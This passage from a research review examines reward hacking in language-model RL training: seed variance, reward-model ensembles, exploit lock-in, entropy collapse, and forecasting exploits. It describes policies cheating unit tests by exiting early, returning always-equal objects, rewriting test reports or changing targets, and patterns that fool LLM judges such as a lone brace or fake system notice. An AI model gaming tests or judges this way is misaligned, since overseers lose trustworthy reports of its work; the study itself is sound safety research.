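The evidence therefore supports only part of the common account. Answers are likely to get longer early in training when the reward favours longer answers and the policy can still write them. The later stages have no consistent order across these tasks and rewards. CHERRL would allow a direct test, since Wang, Hao and colleagues designed it to let researchers add several biases to one judge, though they leave combinations of biases to future work. Counting each pattern from the first checkpoint, in runs with different seeds, would show whether the policy finds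 the biases in a regular order.

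## How much the exploit varies between random seeds (2023 to 2026)

Randomness affects a KL sweep at four points. A reward model starts as a language model trained on general text, and the pretraining seed sets that model's initial weights and which text it is trained on. The fine-tuning seed sets the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the preference comparisons. During policy training, the prompt order and the policy's sampled responses are also random, though a single seed often controls both.

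If researchers repeat a policy run against the same frozen reward model, the reward model's errors stay the same, but the new policy may or may not learn to exploit them. If they also train a new reward model, the errors can change.

Two runs can differ in how much they exploit the reward or in which exploit they find. If one policy pads nine answers in ten and another praises itself in nine answers in ten, they have the same exploitation rate but different exploits. Most published comparisons between seeds measure only how much the runs exploit the reward.

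### Reward models that agree on ordinary text

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the reward model's pretraining seed and fine-tuning seed separately. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. For Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues, the reward models learned from preference comparisons. For news summaries, they learned to judge whether a summary follows from its article.

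Accuracy varied little between seeds on held-out data similar to the training data. At 3 billion parameters, it averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, 69.2 per cent on dialogues and 91.3 per cent on the news task, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

The differences were larger with best-of-n sampling, where one reward model picked the best of n summaries and the others scored its pick. The table shows the results for Reddit summaries at 3 billion parameters, as gains over a single random summary.

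| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Gain, scored by the model that picked | Gain, scored by models with the same pretraining | Gain, scored by models with different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 86% | 78% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 66% | 50% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 43% | 26% |

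About 76 per cent of the gain at every n also appears under reward models with different pretraining, and about 89 per cent appears under those with the same pretraining. Independent Gaussian noise would produce a constant share like this, so up to 3.2 nats, errors specific to one seed inflate the proxy reward but don't reverse the improvement. The shared gain is not necessarily real quality, because it includes any error common to all the reward models.

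Larger reward models agreed less often. At 220 million parameters, two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent at 3 billion. Models that pick different summaries can still share an exploit, since both summaries may be padded.

Eisenstein and colleagues then ran PPO for 20,000 steps at several values of λ, from 0.01 to 0.3 on dialogues and from 0.01 to 0.5 on summaries. On Reddit summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged during training. Agreement fell most at small λ and was substantially lower between models with different pretraining.

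### Ensembles as a measure of seed-specific error

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. If the models make different errors, some of the errors cancel, so the benefit of an ensemble is an indirect measure of how much of the error depends on the seed. Because preference training fixes only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, each seed can add its own constant to all scores for a prompt. This would make a median or minimum across the models meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero.

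They compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble average their members' scores. The table shows gold reward on dialogues, measured by a larger T5 reward model, for policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models.

| λ | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
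|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly matters, but at λ = 0.025 the pretraining ensemble raises gold reward by 1.57 over a single model, and the fine-tuning ensemble raises it by only a quarter as much. Much of the loss in gold reward at this λ therefore came from errors specific to one pretraining seed. Gold reward still fell from 1.75 to 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble, so all five members shared some of the harmful errors.

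At 3 billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble were much closer, at 2.56 and 2.65 for λ = 0.01, compared with 2.25 for a single model. These averages don't show how far the peak in gold reward moves from one reward model to the next. The gold model also learned from the same preference data as the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge instead, they found more decline.

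Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the initial output layer and the order of the data, so their ensembles varied only the fine-tuning seed. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, most proxies had 44 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Besides the mean, they tried two cautious ways of combining the scores rᵢ:

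worst case = minᵢ rᵢ,

uncertainty-weighted = mean(rᵢ) − c · variance(rᵢ).

With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging the ensemble's rewards did when labels were noisy. The ensembles improved final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with λ = 0.01. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2, which substantially reduced gold reward.

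Coste and colleagues also found that when a policy optimised the five reward models' mean score with clean labels, the variance between their scores almost tripled during training. The policy was moving towards responses on which the seeds disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20 per cent when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score.

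Validation loss didn't predict which seeds would overoptimise. In the best-of-n experiments, the reward model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. This is evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, though it comes from only five models.

The effect of the seed was also larger in PPO than in best-of-n. Coste and colleagues compared the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's responses with those from each of five single reward models. The ensemble's win rate had a standard deviation across the five of 0.8 to 1.4 points in best-of-n and 3.1 to 3.7 points in PPO. PPO policies probably move much farther from the initial policy, but the plotted PPO distances can't confirm this because Coste and colleagues computed them with the biased k₂ estimator.

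Eisenstein and colleagues judged ensembles less favourably than Coste and colleagues did, and they attribute this partly to using human preferences rather than synthetic labels. They also counted specific patterns in the outputs, which can reveal an exploit that the gold reward misses.

Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared network. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, averaged over three seeds per method, gold reward fell less with this ensemble than with a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights, worked better than ensembles of output layers. An ensemble can't cancel errors that all its members inherit from a shared pretrained network, and in Eisenstein and colleagues'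 experiments the pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed.

### Exploits that recur across reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked five patterns during PPO to see which exploits persist when the reward model is an ensemble. Using 770-million-parameter reward models, they compared policies trained against individual members of the pretraining ensemble with a policy trained against the whole ensemble.

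On dialogues, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. During training, the share of lists rose to roughly 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its members. Reddit summaries grew substantially longer with the ensemble's members. With the ensemble, both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post doubled in length. On news, where the reward was factual accuracy, every member led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less is less often wrong.

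These results are the best evidence that different reward models can lead to the same exploit. Length and vagueness recurred across pretraining seeds, but the list format reached about half of the responses for only three of the five seeds. With so few seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying frequency is about 15 to 95 per cent.

The experiment probably overstates how much exploits recur, because Eisenstein and colleagues picked the five patterns by hand to show where ensembles fail. An exploit that appeared with only one ensemble member would have been a poor example of that failure, and their results don't show how many such exploits there were.

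They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. In the earlier length example, several straight lines fitted to ordinary responses would all keep rising with length, and the small differences between their slopes would not reveal that true quality had started to fall.

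### Repeating only the policy run

There is less evidence on the effect of the policy's own seed. Coste and colleagues used three policy seeds for their main PPO comparison and one for the other PPO plots, because they had seen little variance in reward. They did not count exploits by seed, so policies with similar gold reward curves could still have used different exploits, such as padding their answers or repeating themselves.

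Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four policies on programming problems with unit tests as the reward, using two seeds per policy and no KL penalty. The tests had three loopholes, which the policies had learned about from synthetic documents: a program could exit before the tests ran, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or change the test report to "passed". Both Olmo policies (7 and 32 billion parameters) learned to hack with both seeds, while neither GPT-OSS policy (20 and 120 billion) learned to hack with either seed.

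Even when two seeds gave the same result on hacking, the runs differed in other behaviour. On Frame Colleague, a test of misaligned behaviour outside the training task, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned responses 65 per cent of the time with the first seed and 39 per cent with the second. The two 32-billion-parameter runs did so 25 and 15 per cent of the time. When the prompt also described the loopholes, the 7-billion-parameter rates were 44 per cent with the first seed and 71 per cent with the second, so neither seed was consistently worse. The plotted hacking rates combine the three loopholes, so two runs with similar rates may have exploited different ones.

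*SimHack* has more repeats. One part of its dataset contains 20 GRPO runs of up to 400 steps, with 10 seeds for each policy model. The prompts show some of the tests, so a policy can hard-code the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. These runs can show how much the onset varies between seeds, but they focus on a single loophole, so they give little evidence about which of several exploits a policy would find. Another part covers 31 settings that differ in the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and other features, so differences in their results reflect the training recipe as well as chance.

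| Experiments | What the seed changed | Number of seeds | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Reward model's pretraining and fine-tuning | 5 × 5 | Scores, picks, gold reward and five patterns |
| Coste and colleagues, reward models | Output layer and order of comparisons | 5 | Gold reward |
| Coste and colleagues, main PPO runs | Policy training | 3 | Gold reward |
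| Golechha and colleagues | Policy training | 2 per policy | Hacking rate and later misalignment |
| *SimHack* | Policy training | 10 per policy | Onset of one kind of exploit |
| Lyu and colleagues | Policy training and how often each exploit was planted | 3 | First exploit |

None of these comparisons separates the effect of prompt order from that of the policy's sampling. That would require runs that fix one and vary the other. The distinction matters if early samples can determine which exploit a policy settles into.

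### How many runs it takes to see an exploit

If an exploit appears in a share q of runs, and runs are independent, the probability that it appears in none of m runs is (1 − q)ᵐ. For an exploit that appears in 20 per cent of runs, this probability is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, with five seeds. It is 5.5 per cent with 13 seeds and falls below 5 per cent with 14.

| Share of runs that find the exploit | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Runs needed for a risk below 5% |
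|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

A rare exploit could appear in some seeds and not others by chance. If the starting policy writes an exploit on average once in 340,000 responses, and training doesn't change that rate before the first occurrence, only about 20 per cent of runs as long as Lyu and colleagues' main ones (76,800 responses) would sample it.

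Published sweeps with one to three seeds are better evidence that an exploit can happen than that it can't. If an exploit doesn't appear in three runs, it could still occur in up to 63 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. The two planted exploits that never appeared in CHERRL had only one run each, and a single run has a one in five chance of missing an exploit that appears in 80 per cent of runs.

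Agreement between a few seeds is also weak evidence. If three runs all find the same exploit first, the data are still compatible with that exploit coming first in only 37 per cent of runs. Ten runs in agreement raise this lower limit to 74 per cent. If two exploits appear in random order, three runs will all show the same order 25 per cent of the time, and six runs will do so 3 per cent of the time.

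These calculations account only for the source of randomness that varies between runs. Suppose one reward model in five overrates self-praise, and every policy trained against such a model finds the exploit. Fourteen policy runs against one reward model would then have an 80 per cent chance of missing the exploit, the same as a single run, while 14 runs against 14 different reward models would have a 4 per cent chance.

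### A table of exploits by run

An average over seeds can hide how individual runs behave. An average exploitation rate of 50 per cent could mean that every policy exploits half the time, or that half the policies always do and the rest never do. If each run switches abruptly but at a different KL distance, the average curve rises gradually even though no single run does.

A table with one row per run avoids this. The invented example below has two reward models and three policy seeds for each. Onset is the KL distance at which an exploit first reaches 10 per cent of responses.

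| Reward model | Policy seed | Padding: onset (nats) | Self-praise: onset (nats) | Lone bracket: onset (nats) | Final responses with any exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 14 | None by 40 | 88% |
| A | 2 | 4 | 12 | None by 40 | 91% |
| A | 3 | 3 | None by 9 | None by 9 | 86% |
| B | 1 | 5 | None by 40 | 22 | 90% |
| B | 2 | 4 | None by 40 | 19 | 87% |
| B | 3 | 5 | None by 40 | 24 | 92% |

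Padding always comes first, and the next exploit depends on the reward model, though the runs look nearly identical in the last column. A sweep that used only reward model A would have missed the brackets, however many policy seeds it had. The third run with A ended at 9 nats, before self-praise appeared in either of the other two, so it provides no evidence against self-praise at 12 or 14 nats. Writing "none by 9" instead of "none" makes this clear.

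To fill in such a table, researchers need to read samples from every run, then count each exploit across all the runs. If they read samples from only one run, they will miss exploits specific to the others. They also need to keep intermediate checkpoints, because an exploit can appear and then disappear. Golechha and colleagues describe a 32-billion-parameter Olmo run that learned to hack, collapsed to almost zero reward and learned to hack again.

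## How a run becomes locked into one exploit (2025 to 2026)

Two policies trained against the same reward model can settle on different exploits, partly because policy-gradient training creates a feedback loop. Each update depends on what the policy already writes, so an exploit that is slightly more common early on can become much more common than others that earn the same reward.

### A head start that grows

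A language model gives each option a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, π(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z). To keep the algebra short, suppose each response has its own logit. Raising z_y slightly raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of every other response x at the rate π(x)π(y). The average reward J therefore changes at the rate

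∂J/∂z_y = π(y) · ( r(y) − J ).

The difference r(y) − J is the response's advantage, A(y). A step of gradient ascent with learning rate η adds η · π(y) · A(y) to the response's logit. Two exploits with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger increase. The logarithm of their ratio grows by η(π₁ − π₂)A per update, so the gap widens faster as it grows.

Suppose a policy writes one exploit 1 per cent of the time, another 0.2 per cent of the time, and an ordinary response otherwise. Both exploits earn a reward of 1 and the ordinary response earns 0. The table uses exact gradients with η = 20. It also shows the natural gradient for comparison, which omits the factor π(y) and adds a multiple of A(y), here 2A(y), to each logit.

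| Updates | Policy gradient: commoner exploit | Policy gradient: rarer exploit | Ratio | Natural gradient: commoner exploit | Natural gradient: rarer exploit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.20% | 5 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.26% | 5.9 | 6.9% | 1.4% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.39% | 7.5 | 33% | 6.6% | 5 |
| 3 | 9.0% | 0.74% | 12 | 69% | 14% | 5 |
| 4 | 74% | 1.4% | 55 | 81% | 16% | 5 |
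| 5 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 83% | 17% | 5 |

Under the policy gradient, the rarer exploit gains probability for four updates because ordinary responses are disappearing, and then the more common exploit displaces it. The natural gradient keeps the ratio between the two exploits at 5. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) prove that the ratio stays constant under any update that multiplies each response's probability by a factor depending only on its reward.

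A higher reward doesn't necessarily make up for a late start. If the rarer exploit had a reward of 2 instead of 1, the more common one would still reach 98 per cent after five updates, and the rarer one wouldn't overtake it until the tenth. The rarer one would need about five times the advantage to match the more common exploit's first logit increase.

Real training differs from this example because responses share parameters, PPO and GRPO limit large changes in probability, and most runs use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. Li and colleagues note that under Adam, a wrong answer that starts behind the correct one can overtake it, which the simple feedback loop can't explain.

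Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how much a low starting frequency delays an exploit. In each run, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned reward for including a particular word. A word that initially appeared in 7.8 per cent of stories took 11 steps to reach half of them, and one that started at 1.6 per cent took 18. Words that started at 0.47 and 0.31 per cent took 44 and 45 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16 per cent, appeared in 47.7 per cent of stories when the run ended at step 100.

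"Tuesday" was about ten times rarer than the word that took 18 steps, and took a little under six times as long. That lies between the ratios for exact gradient ascent on a single logit, which would take about nine times as long, and the natural gradient, which would take about 1.6 times as long. The comparison is rough because the starting frequencies are all multiples of 1/640, and the one for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

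### Exploits that the policy never samples

The table uses exact averages, but a real policy learns from a limited number of samples. With 256 responses per step, the more common exploit would appear about 2.6 times in the first step on average, and the rarer one about 0.5 times. The rarer exploit would outnumber the more common one about 5 per cent of the time, so it could take the early lead by chance in some runs.

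The degenerate response in the opening example has a probability of one in a billion, so it would take about 3.9 million steps on average to first appear. A run can reach such a response sooner only if training first makes the policy more likely to write it. For example, if padded answers ended in a lone bracket once in 10,000 responses, a policy that always padded would produce the bracket about once every 39 steps.

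In Prime Intellect's runs, rewarding "Tuesday" also raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and made "crystal" and "lantern" rarer, apparently because the model switched from fairy tales to adventures. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, had almost no such side effects. An early exploit can therefore make some later exploits more likely and others less likely.

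Prime Intellect conclude that any exploit can emerge, however rare, if the policy sometimes produces it. But even "Tuesday" was more than a million times as common as the degenerate response, so these runs don't show that an exploit as rare as that response would emerge in a run of practical length.

### Entropy collapse

As one response takes over, the policy's entropy falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on maths and programming, by default without a KL penalty. They defined entropy H as the average of −ln π over the tokens the policy generates.

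On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy R closely followed

R = b − a · exp(H),

with a and b fitted for each model and dataset. The formula implies that accuracy can't exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. For the Qwen2.5 family, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about 1 percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve. Cui and colleagues caution that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models or with data from older policies.

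The researchers chose tasks with checkable answers specifically to avoid reward hacking, so their law relating performance to entropy describes correct reasoning. Under the law, performance always rises as entropy falls, so it could not describe a run in which true quality rises and then falls while entropy falls throughout.

Cui and colleagues also derived what drives the fall. To a first approximation, one policy-gradient update changes entropy by

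ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( ln π, π · A ),

where the covariance is over the policy's own choices. Under the natural gradient, A replaces π · A. Entropy falls when the policy raises the probability of choices that are already common, and rises when it raises that of rare ones. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the covariance stayed positive and closely tracked the fall in entropy.

A new exploit can therefore raise entropy at first. In the earlier table, the entropy of the choice between the three responses rises from 0.07 to 0.63 nats over the first four policy-gradient updates, then drops to 0.006 after the fifth. An alarm triggered by low entropy would go off only after the exploit had taken over.

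Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to any exploit. PPO and GRPO stop rewarding an increase or decrease in a token's probability once the change passes a limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it, even when rewards are random. It also reports that adjusting the two limits prevented entropy collapse in maths training.

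Cui and colleagues propose two remedies. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient for a small random selection of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the largest contributions. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the public training library verl, the two methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Neither result involves exploits. Both remedies act on choices that are already common and well rewarded, so they would probably slow an exploit that was taking over but do little to stop a rare one from starting.

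Higher entropy doesn't reliably mean better performance either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter policy still solved 71 per cent of a set of maths problems. The accuracy of a Clip-Cov run with a model of the same size fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Its responses had grown to the length limit and almost never included a final answer in the required form. Nearly every sample failed, so most updates had no reward differences to use. A run can become stuck in a behaviour that earns nothing, as well as in one that earns a high reward.

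### Whether the objective is to blame

The feedback loop comes from the training algorithm, but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the penalised objective is often collapsed too. As the crossing rule implies, a small λ makes the optimum nearly one-sided, and no λ evens out the probabilities of responses with equal rewards.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the policy can't collapse, because the KL-penalised optimum gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. This sounds like the opposite result, but the two papers define collapse differently. In the four-type example at λ = 0.05, every type keeps a non-zero probability, but 99.8 per cent of responses are degenerate.

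An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the objective is only part of the explanation. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for answering either "1" or "2", at several values of λ and with several seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model preferred. Any run that settled on "2" can't have reached the penalised optimum, because that optimum keeps the starting model's preference at every λ. These runs are good evidence that the training path affects the result, though both answers were correct and neither was an exploit.

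*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, with or without a KL penalty. It argues that a penalty only counteracts collapse and needs careful tuning. The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability π(y), which cancels the same factor in the logit update. A policy trained this way without a penalty produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* instead attributes collapse to the update rule, and proposes one in which repeating an action provides only a limited total amount of reinforcement.

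These explanations are compatible. With a weak penalty, the optimal policy can strongly favor one outcome, and policy gradient training can also lose variety that the optimal policy would keep. But the experiments and arguments are about variety among good outcomes, and none of them tracks which of several reward model errors a policy exploits.

### Two models, two loopholes

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), policies settled on different exploits of the same reward. The task is to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The policy returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it. It can cheat by making the test always pass or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Either exploit gets the full proxy reward. The gold reward comes from an exact check of the original problem.

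Among responses that cheated, two Qwen2.5 policies used almost entirely different methods.

| Policy | Training | Cheating rate | Cheats that rewrote the test | Cheats that changed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on examples, then RL | 85.0% | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 3 billion parameters | RL alone | 60.0% | 0% | 100% |

These rates come from ordinary sampling. When the policies always chose the most likely token, the larger one cheated 96.3 per cent of the time and the smaller one 60.7 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues interpret the larger policy's jump as a sign of collapse onto one strategy. But a fully collapsed policy would behave the same way under both methods, so it is stronger evidence that nearly all of each policy's cheats were of one kind even under ordinary sampling.

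The most likely reason for the difference is the fine-tuning data. It contained about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in about 1.2 per cent of them, for instance by rewriting the test. This made one exploit more likely than the others from the start, as in the earlier derivation. However, the two policies also differ in size, and Khalifa and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters for the larger one but all the parameters of the smaller one. They report no repeated runs of either policy.

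Other results from the paper avoid the confound of model size, but they only cover how much a policy cheats. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model, it hardly ever cheated during the same RL training. They also fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent contained cheating. All three models began cheating latest with the 5 per cent mixture. Llama 3.2 ended at a similar cheating rate of about 80 per cent with every mixture, so for that model the share of cheating examples mainly affected timing. Qwen2.5 levelled off at about 19 per cent with the 5 per cent mixture and reached roughly 45 to 52 per cent with the others.

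One of those models was the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that changed the target under RL alone. The published breakdown of methods covers only the two policies in the table, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning on the examples switched this model to rewriting tests.

The exploit a policy uses most can also depend on the task. After training on Countdown-Code, the 7-billion-parameter policy cheated in 38 per cent of the HumanEval programming solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3 per cent for the original model. It cheated by hard-coding answers to those tests. However, the monitor's instructions defined cheating as hard-coding, so this doesn't show that the policy had stopped rewriting tests.

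### One exploit across many prompts

The derivation so far covers a single prompt, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one can spread to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters. It answered 64 multiplication problems by choosing from 100 two-digit strings, which let the researchers compute every probability exactly. For each problem, a checker accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. The researchers varied the number of problems for which the checker accepted the same wrong answer, while keeping its total number of errors fixed.

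A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every problem, and the checker accepts a share V of the policy's responses on each. The wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where the checker rejects it. If a share u of the problems accept it, the average push on it is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

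The wrong answer spreads while u exceeds V and declines when u is below V. V usually rises during training, so an exploit that works on 60 per cent of problems could spread early and decline later. An exploit that works on every problem, such as a lone bracket that a judge accepts after any question, never declines for this reason. The calculation indicates only a tendency, because in the real network the policy gives each answer more often on some problems than others, and the problems influence one another unequally.

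Li and colleagues tracked the hack fraction, which is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over problems. The hack fraction started at about 0.128. In one experiment, each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and training reduced the hack fraction to 0.025 while accuracy reached 97.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, the same wrong answer worked on every problem, and the hack fraction averaged 0.160 and accuracy 84.0 per cent. Sharing parameters therefore suppressed narrow exploits and favoured widespread ones.

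Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network to check that sharing was the cause, and the effect of u almost disappeared. The direction of the change also depended on the learning rate. At three times the selected rate, the universal exploit grew in all ten runs, by an average of 0.60, but at ten times that rate even the single-problem exploits grew.

Individual runs also varied widely around the average for the universal exploit. At the selected learning rate, the ten final hack fractions ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11. These runs used exact gradients, so random sampling of responses can't explain the spread. The seed changed the network's initial weights and the choice of wrong answers, which was enough to make policies that started out similar finish with very different hack fractions.

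### What a KL penalty does to the mix

A KL penalty counteracts both effects of sharing. The checker gives all accepted answers the same reward, so the optimum under the penalty keeps the starting model's proportions of correct and wrong answers among those accepted. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, raising λ to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting level. Accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent because the penalty undid a change that had been beneficial.

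Roughly two-thirds of this loss came from the mix itself. If the checker accepted every response, a hack fraction of about 0.128 would still allow 87.2 per cent accuracy. The rest of the loss came from rejected answers that the penalty kept in use. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the starting model's mix is better than the one training would reach. A penalty should help more when the exploit is universal and the learning rate amplifies it.

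The network is tiny, and Li and colleagues planted the exploits through its initial training, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how much a KL penalty would reduce a large language model's accuracy. The result does show that a penalty can preserve an exploit that training would otherwise remove.

### What more entropy would do

Methods that preserve entropy could prevent a policy from committing to its first exploit, but they could also keep it sampling until it finds a worse one. The effect depends on how they preserve entropy. A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, as this identity from *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows:

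−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · ln π₀(y).

The last term discourages responses that the reference policy finds improbable. An entropy bonus without it treats fluent text and gibberish alike.

The next table applies several objectives to the four-type example, using 1/λ = 3.7 for those that have a coefficient. For simplicity, each type is now a single response. "Equalised rewards" is GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy for collapse. It adjusts the rewards above a threshold, here 1, so that all responses above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum.

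| Objective | Good | Padded | Degenerate | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 61% | 25% | ~0 | 0.69 |
| KL penalty with equalised rewards | 31% | 31% | 31% | −0.22 |
| Reward divided by probability, no penalty | 17% | 33% | 50% | −0.73 |
| Entropy bonus alone | 0.1% | 2% | 98% | −1.94 |

All three alternatives to the plain KL penalty make the degenerate response common, because they rely on the proxy reward to identify good responses. With a sound reward, they would protect rare good answers. A policy would still have to sample the degenerate response before learning to produce it, so it might keep padding its responses for a long time.

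More variety doesn't always lead to more exploitation. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on chat prompts and scored it with a second reward model not used in training. The two versions of their method scored 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for a similar algorithm, although the proxy rewards were in the same range. The differences are about one to two standard errors, and they did not count exploits. The second reward model may also share some of the first one's errors, so the higher scores could reflect better answers or exploits that both models reward.

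## Predicting the first exploit before training (2026)

Policy gradients favour exploits that the policy already writes, so the starting policy's outputs should help predict which exploit will take over. The judge's verdicts should provide the remaining information, because training does not reinforce a pattern that is never rewarded. Lyu and colleagues combined the two measurements into a forecast, recorded it before training and tested it in 46 runs.

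### Exposure

A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that show it, and its acceptance rate is the share of problems on which the judge marks it as correct. With N responses per training step,

exposure = N × propensity × acceptance rate.

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of responses in the first training step that contain the pattern and are rewarded. Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step. If the policy writes nothing but "Thought process:" in 4 per cent of its responses and the judge accepts this 61 per cent of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.61, or about 6.2. A pattern that the judge accepts 95 per cent of the time but that appears in only 0.3 per cent of responses has an exposure of about 0.7.

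A similar product, an exploit's starting frequency times its advantage in reward, had already predicted how much the exploit reduces accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker accept any response containing a chosen trigger. Accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent with the trigger "python" and levelled off at 64.3 per cent with the opener "Certainly", compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues planted the flaw in the checker, whereas Lyu and colleagues used flaws that real judges already have.

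### Fourteen planted exploits

Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 patterns that earlier studies had used to fool LLM judges. They include a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", a fake system notice and an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. The task was maths problems with whole-number answers, and an exact checker supplied the gold reward.

The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so their combined exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by exploits. Each pattern replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the answers. These doses rotated between three groups of patterns from one seed to the next, so every pattern had every dose over three seeds and propensity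 did not depend on what the judges accept.

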